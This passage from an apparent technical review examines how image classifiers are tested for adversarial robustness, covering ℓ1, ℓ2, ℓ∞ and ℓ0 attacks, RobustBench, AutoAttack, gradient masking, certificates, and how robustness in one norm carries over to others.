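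| Images and model | ℓ1-APGD, conventional | ℓ1-APGD, capped | FMN, conventional | FMN, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 84.0% | 32.6% | 81.2% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.9% | 49.2% | 82.8% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 44.5% | 69.0% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

Shirian and Vadaei call this comparison descriptive because the cap and the budget changed together. In the CIFAR rows, both attacks lost around half of their success or more under the cap, even though their budget was four times as large. A larger budget can't reduce the success of a perfect search, so the cap must have removed many successful perturbations unless the searches worked much worse under it. Both CIFAR networks are convolutional, which counts against the idea that only defended transformers are sensitive to the cap.

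The ImageNet row doesn't support that conclusion. For a 224×224 image, the capped budget is about 39 times the conventional one, and the larger budget could easily explain ℓ1-APGD's gain.

The main experiment in *Don't Waste the Noise* tested where an attack should place its change once a cap is in place. Ordinary gradient attacks, adapted to the cap and the shared budget, put about 11% of their change in the 10% of image locations to which the model was most sensitive, close to the 10% an even spread would put there. Shirian and Vadaei added a reward for moving change from less sensitive locations to more sensitive ones, without altering the set of allowed perturbations. With this reward, the share rose to between 19% and 30%, and the success rate rose on all ten defended models, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points.

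Part of the gain came simply from making the change uneven. On one CIFAR-10 model, success was 10.2% without the reward, 14.2% when the reward followed a randomly shuffled sensitivity map, and 19.6% with the real map. As the weight of the reward increased, the change kept gathering in the most sensitive locations, but success peaked at 20.6% and then fell to 14.7%. ℓ1-APGD, which had no such reward, also outperformed the attack with the reward under the same cap on all three models in the table.

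### Between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Duhme and colleagues studied concentration without a cap by varying the norm from p = 1 to p = 2. They attacked nine convolutional and transformer network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of traffic signs.

For a linear model with gradient g, the best perturbation under an ℓp budget, ignoring the pixel range, changes each coordinate in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). If g = (4, 2, 1, 1), the changes are in the ratio 4:2:1:1 at p = 2, 16:4:1:1 at p = 1.5 and about 102:10:1:1 at p = 1.3. As p approaches 1, the change concentrates on the most sensitive coordinate, so perturbations should keep getting sparser.

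Averaged over models and image datasets, the Gini and Hoyer measures of sparsity peaked near p = 1.3. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Duhme and colleagues therefore recommend values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 for attacks that are both sparse and smooth. The optimal values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were mostly higher.

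Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a change of solver. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which doesn't need a projection, from p = 1.01 upwards. This can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not a decline from 1.3 down to 1.01, where the solver stays the same. Their choice of budgets may also contribute. They matched the attacks by their effect on accuracy, so sparse attacks that work poorly on a model get a larger budget. Once the best coordinates reach the limits of the pixel range, the extra change goes to other coordinates.

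The paper contradicts itself on which ℓ1 solver produces sparser perturbations. Duhme and colleagues first describe ℓ1-APGD's perturbations as noticeably less sparse than those of Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01, but they later cite the same Gini and Hoyer curves for the opposite claim. In a separate count of changed pixels, ℓ1-APGD was again less sparse for most models, so the opposite claim is probably a slip. Either way, the solver affects the shape of the perturbations enough that an apparent difference between two norms can come from the algorithms used.

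Adversarial training made the attacks much denser. With p close to 1, attacks on the undefended transformers changed a large share of the pixels, while attacks on the adversarially trained models had to change almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks. They measured density with the ℓ0 count, which probably overstates how evenly the attacks spread their change.

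Adversarial training seems to have had the opposite effect on the XCiT models, leaving ℓ1-APGD more dependent on large changes, but the two groups of models trained on different perturbations. Duhme and colleagues drew a new p between 1 and 2 for each training example, so their models had seen many sparse perturbations. The XCiT models had seen only ℓ∞-bounded ones, which spread small changes over many points. Both results would be expected if training mainly removes the weaknesses that its own perturbations exploit, so that later attacks succeed with perturbations of a different shape. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network also fits this explanation, since ℓ1-APGD could still succeed against it with changes capped at 32/255.

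## How do standard benchmarks test robustness, and how can they miss an attack?

If training against one kind of perturbation leaves a model open to others, its robustness score depends heavily on which perturbations the test allows. Researchers usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack and compare defences on the RobustBench leaderboard. Both measure robust accuracy at one budget in one norm.

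### What RobustBench ranks

In May 2026 RobustBench had seven tables. Three ranked ℓ∞ robustness, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and one ranked ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10. The other three measured accuracy on common corruptions such as fog, which are not designed to fool the model. In their original paper, Croce and colleagues named ℓ0 and ℓ1 perturbations and patches as candidates for new tables, but none had been added.

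On 2 April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table. It was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99 entries, with 44.04% accuracy under attack.

Entries need a public paper and must meet three conditions:

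- The model's gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.
- The same image always gets the same answer, so the model uses no randomness.
- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without removing the perturbations those attacks would otherwise find. Testing such a defence properly requires an adaptive attack, which a person designs specifically for it. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules bias the leaderboard because they prefer this bias to unreliable scores.

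### The usual budgets

The table shows the usual budgets. The third column is the largest change an attacker can make to every coordinate at once, and the fourth is the largest change to a single coordinate if the others stay the same. Both columns are in steps of 1/255, and the ImageNet figures assume 224×224 images. The leading scores for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and ImageNet come from the May 2026 tables of Croce and colleagues.

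| Images and norm | Budget | Every coordinate | One coordinate | Leading robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 127.5 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0 | 255 | no leaderboard |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 | 4 | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 255 | no leaderboard |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40 | 0.07 | 255 | no leaderboard |

The three budgets without a leaderboard appear only in papers. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) treat all six as the standard reference budgets, but papers differ most in the ℓ1 budget they use on ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues used 20, and Shirian and Vadaei used 60.

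The 8/255 limit goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Later papers kept it, sometimes rounding it to 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Croce and colleagues took their limits from this literature, reasoning that perturbations within them should leave the correct label unchanged. That is a reason not to set the limit much higher, but it doesn't explain the choice of 8/255 in particular, since any smaller limit would meet the same condition.

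### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers would have nothing to tune. Many published defences had looked strong only because their designers had tested them with badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size, and its loss tends to level off after a few steps. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and it then resumes from the best point so far.
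2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which still works when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which adds a minimum-norm search to APGD's fixed-budget ones. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square regions of the image and keeps a change if the loss improves, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore succeed where the gradient is useless.

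Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and all four attacks fail. By then AutoAttack has run 1,900 gradient-based steps on it in addition to the 5,000 queries.

In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues show how robust accuracy is calculated. A defended CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of those, and a version of the second attack made it misclassify one of the remaining 27. The model therefore withstood both attacks on 26 of the 50 images, for a robust accuracy of 52%. The full test on this model gives 59.53%, so a sample of 50 is much too small for a real evaluation.

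Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack's loss and step size. Across 43 ℓ∞-trained models, Croce and Hein found an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under the best version of ordinary projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss. They also ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

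### Outside the permitted set

A test can miss a successful perturbation because it exceeds the test's budget. Changing a single pixel from black to white, as described earlier, exceeds the budget of every adversarial table on RobustBench, so those tests could not find this change even if AutoAttack were improved.

A network's high score can therefore be correct even if the network has a large weakness that the benchmark doesn't measure. Shirian and Vadaei's conventional ℓ1 attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on most images, and that network has the same design as the ℓ∞ leader. The ranking of defences can also change with the norm or the budget. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use, because norm-bounded changes may not represent realistic threats.

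### Inside the set, where the search fails

A test can also miss a perturbation within its budget because the attack fails to find it. For example, Zhong and Liu's scattered-pixel attacks missed blocks of pixels that were within the budget. In such cases the score itself is wrong, and a better attack at the same budget can correct it.

Gradient masking is a common cause. The model's gradient gives the attack no useful direction, although a successful perturbation lies within the budget. The simplest case involves only the scale of the model's scores. For a model with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

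gradient of loss = p × (gradient of the wrong class's score − gradient of the correct class's score)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. If the correct class's score leads by 10, p is about 0.00005, which is small but still large enough for the attack to use. If the designer multiplies both scores by 100, the lead becomes 1,000 and p becomes e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to exactly zero. The model still classifies every image as it did before, so it is no more robust, but the attack now has no gradient to follow.

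Croce and Hein found that nearly all the entries of the gradient were zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and projected gradient descent hardly worked against it. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the attack effective again.

The DLR loss prevents this particular failure:

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Scores of 9, 6 and 3, with the correct class first, give −3/6 = −0.5. Scores of 900, 600 and 300 also give −0.5, because the scale cancels out.

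Some masking is harder to remove. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) proposed a network that keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient predicts them poorly even a short distance away. The paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack cut this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut it to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on another network with the same defence cut that network's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

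Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, yet it lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after gradient-based attacks with full access to the model had finished. This was a warning sign, so Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack display an automatic warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

AutoAttack has sometimes shown a false improvement in robustness near the top of the leaderboard. The table lists four cases in which researchers added a component to an already adversarially trained network. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal signals, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The scores come from the CIFAR-10 table and the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100.

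| Network and addition | Without the addition | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 + MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 + neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

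Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack every network scored lower than it had without the addition. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack replaced the non-smooth component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, the stronger attack also included perturbations made against the original network. RobustBench ranks models by the best known attack, so the first MeanSparse network is second rather than first in the CIFAR-10 table.

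AutoAttack looks much more reliable on single networks with ordinary adversarial training. When the CIFAR-10 table lists a result from a stronger attack on such a network, that result is at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's. On the leading CIFAR-100 network, a newer attack, MALT, lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.01 points. But many entries have not been tested with further attacks, and attacks that all follow gradients could miss the same perturbation.

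### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer on a given image, so within the permitted set there is no search that could fail. One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each number in the network could take. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the correct class leads by:

lead = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4

At x = (0.5, 0.3) the lead is 0.5. If each input can move by up to 0.03, the lead can fall by at most 0.03 × (2 + 3) = 0.15. The lead stays above zero, so the answer is certified. In a deep network, the method repeats this calculation layer by layer. It treats the numbers in each layer as if they could all take their worst values at once, which may be impossible, so the ranges tend to become too wide. An image without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

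The lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks nearly meet for one entry on RobustBench, a small CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). Its designers proved that at least 32.24% of test images are robust at 8/255, and 32.64% were still classified correctly after AutoAttack. Only about 40 of the 10,000 images were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. Making the network this verifiable greatly reduced its accuracy, and it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

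Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. It gives a guarantee, usually in ℓ2, that holds with a stated high probability. It scales to larger networks, but RobustBench's standard rules exclude classifiers that use randomness.

A certificate covers only the set of changes it specifies, so a certificate for small changes to every input doesn't rule out an attack that makes a large change to one. In the example with two inputs, no change of up to 0.03 per input can alter the answer, but raising x₂ alone by 0.2 changes the answer by reducing the lead to −0.1.

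### How near is an attack to the best known one?

Few models have certificates as tight as that one, so testers usually can't tell how far an attack is from the true worst case. AttackBench compares each attack with its rivals instead. Cinà and colleagues give every attack the same maximum number of passes through the model. For each image, they keep the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These sizes give a best-known curve of robust accuracy against budget, and the score measures how close one attack's own curve comes to it:

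optimality = (A × E − area under the attack's curve) / (A × E − area under the best-known curve)

A is the model's clean accuracy, E is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and both areas cover budgets from 0 to E. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1.

Suppose the smallest known perturbations for three correctly classified images have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and one attack finds sizes 1, 2.5 and 4. A is 1 and E is 3. The area under the best-known curve is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. For the other attack, the 4 counts as 3 because the curve stops at 3, so the area is 2.17. The attack's optimality is (3 − 2.17) / (3 − 2) = 0.83.

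Scionis and colleagues calculated this score for AutoAttack on 30 defended models. AutoAttack doesn't report minimum perturbation sizes, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. It scored between 98.3% and 99.9% for ℓ∞, but as low as 93.7% for ℓ2 and 93.6% for ℓ1. On these models, AutoAttack is close to the best known attacks for ℓ∞, the norm where researchers use it most, but less consistent for ℓ2 and ℓ1. The score doesn't account for perturbations that every attack in the comparison missed.

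### How rare are successful perturbations?

Robust accuracy treats an image with one successful perturbation the same as an image with billions. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) proposes "adversarial sparsity", a measure of how hard successful perturbations are to find. Despite the name, it does not measure how few pixels a perturbation changes. In the ℓ∞ version, every perturbation changes every coordinate by the full budget.

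The ℓ∞ version starts from random noise that moves each coordinate up or down by ε. The attacker may then choose the direction for some randomly selected coordinates, while the rest keep their random directions. The measure is the number of coordinates the attacker must control to change the answer, averaged over many random starts. A higher number means successful perturbations are rarer.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average was 57 of 3,072 coordinates. If successful perturbations were spread evenly among all patterns of increases and decreases, about one pattern in 2^57 would work. Adversarially trained networks needed between 202 and 277 coordinates, counting only images that an attack could still break.

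The ℓ2 version picks a random direction and measures the angle between it and the nearest successful perturbation of length ε. The average angle was about 10 degrees for the undefended network and 30 to 34 degrees for the adversarially trained ones.

The measure can separate defences that do nothing from those that help a little. Olivier and Raj tested several old defences that process the image before classification. Strong attacks reduce all of them to 0% robust accuracy. JPEG compression raised the ℓ∞ figure from 57 to 81, so it had removed some successful perturbations. Feature squeezing, which reduces the precision of the colours, raised it only to 60. No defence raised the ℓ2 figure, which suggests that any apparent ℓ2 robustness came from gradient masking.

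Among the strong models, those with higher robust accuracy often had lower ℓ∞ figures. One network with 47% robust accuracy scored 277, while another with 66% scored 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training mainly protects the images that had few successful perturbations to begin with. Those images then drop out of the average, leaving the more vulnerable ones.

The ℓ2 angle may add less information than it seems to. Random noise of this size has little effect on most models, so nearly all the damage must come from the part of the perturbation the attacker controls. At an angle of 10 degrees and a budget of 0.5, that part has a length of about 0.09. If the noise had no effect, the angle would depend only on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, which minimum-norm attacks already estimate.

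## Does resisting ℓ∞ attacks mean resisting attacks in other norms?

Resisting every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 guarantees resistance only to tiny perturbations in the other norms. In practice, ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models resist ℓ2 attacks far better than this guarantee implies, but ℓ1 attacks at the usual budget fool them on most images, as do attacks that change 20 pixels. Some ImageNet models do comparatively well in every norm, and nobody has yet shown why.

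### What one norm guarantees about another

No coordinate can change by more than the perturbation's total change (ℓ1) or its Euclidean length (ℓ2). A model that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 8/255 therefore also resists every ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbation up to that size. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger ℓ1 or ℓ2 sizes, because an attacker could put the whole change into one coordinate and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. The usual limits of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 are about 16 and 380 times larger than 8/255.

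In the other direction, the worst case is a small change to every coordinate. For a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change every coordinate by 2.3/255, so it covers any ℓ∞ perturbation up to that size. The table gives all the guarantees for an image with these dimensions.

| A model that resists | must resist ℓ∞ up to | must resist ℓ2 up to | must resist ℓ1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
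| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 of 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

An ℓ1 guarantee of 12 also covers any change to 12 coordinates, or four whole pixels, because no coordinate can move by more than 1. An ℓ0 guarantee does not cover a faint change to every coordinate.

### What two norms guarantee together

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) asked what a model that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks must also resist in the norms between. For ℓ2, the answer is the length of the shortest perturbation that exceeds both budgets:

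√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (D − 1) )

Such a perturbation needs one coordinate just above ε∞ and a total change just above ε₁. It is shortest when the rest of the total is spread evenly over the other coordinates. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the formula gives a length of 0.218, only slightly more than the 0.217 that follows from the ℓ₁ guarantee alone.

For a linear classifier the guarantee is nearly three times as large, and the dual norms show why. Suppose the classifier has weights w and gives the right answer by a margin m. If it resists ℓ1 changes of 12, its largest weight is at most m/12. If it also resists ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, its weights add up to at most m/(8/255) in absolute value. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the product of these two limits, so the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation has a length of at least:

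m/‖w‖₂ ≥ √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.614

That is above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein derive an exact version, which gives the same figure to three decimal places and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

The linear formula seems to describe neural networks better than the general one, even though they aren't linear. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) briefly retrained an ℓ∞-trained network against several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ with 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 with 24. The two budgets in each pair have the same product, so the linear formula predicts the same ℓ2 robustness for every pair, while the general formula guarantees ℓ2 radii from 0.13 to 0.44, depending on the pair. The measured ℓ2 curves were similar for every pair.

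A model that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks will therefore probably resist ℓ2 attacks as well. Models trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations rarely resist ℓ1 perturbations of size 12, so this inference rarely applies to them.

### One architecture, three kinds of training

The clearest comparison comes from the same 2021 paper, in which each copy of a PreActResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks in a single norm. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under attack at the usual perturbation budgets, averaged over three training runs.

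| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Each model does best in the norm it trained on. ℓ∞ training carries over well to ℓ2 but hardly at all to ℓ1, while ℓ1 training gives almost as much ℓ2 robustness as ℓ2 training does. Every row uses the same architecture and data, so the differences come from the training norm.

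Croce and Hein attribute this to the shapes of the perturbations, which differ most between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In their 2019 experiments on undefended models, none of the successful perturbations from ℓ1 attacks fell within the ℓ∞ budget, and none from ℓ∞ attacks fell within the ℓ1 budget. These results show only where the attacks ended up. The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues show that an ℓ1 attack can often succeed within the ℓ∞ limit when its search is confined to that limit.

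Further training can reduce a network's weakness to ℓ1 attacks. Three passes through the training data with ℓ1 attacks raised a large ℓ∞-trained model's ℓ1 robust accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%.

Robustness to one type of perturbation transfers unevenly to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types, including elastic distortions, against adversarially trained models on 100 ImageNet classes. Training on elastic distortions transferred poorly and sometimes made models weaker against other attacks. According to the paper, the result depends on the range of perturbation sizes tested.

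### Thirty defended models

In the broadest comparison, a July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 models (C1 to C20) and ten defended ImageNet models (I1 to I10). They ran AutoAttack in three norms on 1,000 images per model. The table shows the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets. C10 and C11 are both ResNet-18 networks from the same earlier paper.

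| Model | Trained on | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

Twelve of the CIFAR-10 models were trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. One of them, C14, had 0.0% accuracy under attack in all three norms. Its defence depends on rejecting suspicious inputs, and Croce and Hein note that it isn't robust without that option. The other eleven kept 51% to 68% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 58% to 71% under ℓ2, but only 5% to 17% under ℓ1. All four ℓ2-trained models were more accurate than these eleven under ℓ1, at 26% to 43%, but less accurate under ℓ∞.

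The ℓ0-trained C16 has almost no robustness to attacks in the other three norms. During training, the attacker could change only a limited number of pixels, each by any amount, so C16 was never trained on slight changes to the whole image.

### Scores in different norms have no common scale

C6 scores 66.5% under ℓ∞ attacks and 9.1% under ℓ1 attacks, but we can't conclude from these scores alone that it is weaker against ℓ1 attacks. The budgets, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, come from separate conventions, and there is no common scale for comparing them. With a small enough ℓ1 budget, the same model would score higher under ℓ1 than it does under ℓ∞ at 8/255.

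The measured ℓ1 robustness of the ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S12 for ImageNet depends heavily on the ℓ1 budget. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found 22.7% robust accuracy with a budget of 75, while Croce and Hein found 2.7% with a budget of 255.

Comparing two models at the same norm and budget avoids this problem. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, C8 keeps 52.0% and C6 keeps 9.1%, so C6 falls far short of what another defence has achieved against the same set of perturbations.

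### Rankings from whole curves

Scionis and colleagues also measured robust accuracy across the whole range of perturbation budgets in four norms, including ℓ0. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and runs aimed at nine wrong classes, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, so an algorithm chose an ensemble that needs less for each norm. It repeatedly gave more passes through the model to the attack that most reduced the gap to the best known curve per extra pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. It chose the ensembles using 17 models, and the researchers tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

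The two methods were closer when each norm was tested only at its usual budget. On the 13 test models, the ensembles lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under ℓ2 and 0.6 points more under ℓ1, while AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more under ℓ∞. C6's ℓ1 score drops from 9.1% to 7.8%. Corrections of this size don't change the pattern in the table.

To rank the models, they compared each with an imaginary model that matches the best defence in the pool on every image:

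score = (model's average smallest successful perturbation) / (imaginary model's average)

Suppose model A is fooled by perturbations of size 1 and 4 on two images, and model B by perturbations of size 3 and 2. The imaginary model needs 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. A and B both average 2.5, so each scores 2.5/3.5, or 71%. But B is more robust at a budget of 1.5, where it classifies both images correctly and A classifies only one. At a budget of 3.5, A is more robust, since it classifies one image correctly and B classifies neither.

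The table gives the resulting ranks among the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Trained on | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best model under ℓ∞ ranks in the bottom half under every other norm. Under ℓ0, the top seven models are the two trained on ℓ0, the one trained on ℓ1, three of those trained on ℓ2, and C9. The best model trained only on ℓ∞ ranks eighth.

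The ℓ0 scores of the two ℓ0-trained models are probably too high. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results unreliable for defences with misleading gradients. Sparse training tends to produce such gradients, as it did in Zhong and Liu's model.

### Rankings also change with the budget

Even within one norm, how models rank depends on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

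At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 has 71.1% accuracy and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 is more accurate at larger budgets. Under ℓ∞, I1 also becomes more accurate than I3 as the budget grows. C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ over the whole curve of accuracy against budget, but third at 8/255, behind C4 and C19.

Some of these changes in ranking mean little. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on clean images. At very large budgets, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero, so a few images determine the order.

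The whole-curve score doesn't require picking one budget, but it still depends on a judgement about how much each budget matters. It weights every budget equally up to the point where even the imaginary model fails. Images that withstand very large perturbations therefore strongly influence the average, although perturbations that large may change the correct answer. A tester who cares only about faint changes may reasonably prefer the score at 8/255.

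### Sparse attacks on models trained in other norms

Zhong and Liu tested publicly available CIFAR-10 models with an attacker who could change any 20 pixels. The table shows how much accuracy each group kept under sparse-AutoAttack. The last row contains their own models, whose scores are probably too high.

| Trained on | Number of models | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 1 | 0.0% |
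| ℓ∞ | 4 | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 16.8–16.9% |
| ℓ0, with Sparse-PGD | 2 | 36.2–61.7% |

The ℓ∞- and ℓ2-trained models classify 85% to 95% of clean images correctly, so the attack removes nearly all of their accuracy. ℓ2 training has no consistent advantage over ℓ∞ training here. The table includes two methods used with both norms on the same architecture. With one, the ℓ2 version kept 10.2% accuracy and the ℓ∞ version 5.9%. With the other, the ℓ2 version kept 4.9% and the ℓ∞ version 6.7%.

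ℓ1 training helps most among the methods that don't use an ℓ0 attack. Zhong and Liu suggest two related reasons. The ℓ1 norm is the closest convex substitute for the ℓ0 count, and ℓ1 attacks produce fairly sparse perturbations, so the model has seen something similar in training. The protection is still limited, since 20 pixels have 60 coordinates and can add up to a total change of 60, five times the ℓ1 training budget.

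Croce and Hein found a larger advantage when they kept the architecture the same. Against their ℓ0 attack, a WideResNet-28-10 had 7.3% accuracy after ℓ∞ training, 13.2% after ℓ2 training and 40.9% after ℓ1 training.

The type of ℓ0 attack also affects how robust ℓ∞-trained models look. Random search beat the gradient-based attacks on these models, while the gradient-based attacks did better on the ℓ1- and ℓ2-trained ones. On one ℓ∞-trained model, the best gradient-based attack left 9.0% accuracy, random search left 6.1%, and sparse-AutoAttack, which combines them, left 5.3%. An ℓ0 test that uses only gradient-based attacks will therefore tend to overestimate the robustness of ℓ∞-trained models, though only by a few points in this case.

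### ImageNet models that rank well in every norm

On ImageNet, by contrast, three ℓ∞-trained models from Singh and colleagues (I4, I9 and I10) are among the top four of the ten models in every norm. I4 ranks first under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 and third under ℓ∞. At the usual budgets, it keeps 51.3% accuracy under ℓ∞, 34.3% under ℓ2 and 40.9% under ℓ1. I1 is close under ℓ∞, at 45.2%, but keeps only 6.5% under ℓ2 and 8.6% under ℓ1.

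The published whole-curve scores give a rank correlation of 0.85 between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 rankings of the ten ImageNet models, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Among the eleven ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models other than C14, the correlation is only 0.10. A high ℓ∞ rank was therefore a useful sign of a high ℓ1 rank on ImageNet, but almost useless as one among these CIFAR-10 models.

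The ImageNet models differ more in overall quality than the CIFAR-10 models, which makes their rankings under different norms more likely to agree. Their ℓ∞ robust accuracy ranges from 27.7% to 53.9%, compared with 51.0% to 67.8% for the eleven CIFAR-10 models, and several old, weak ImageNet models rank at the bottom in every norm.

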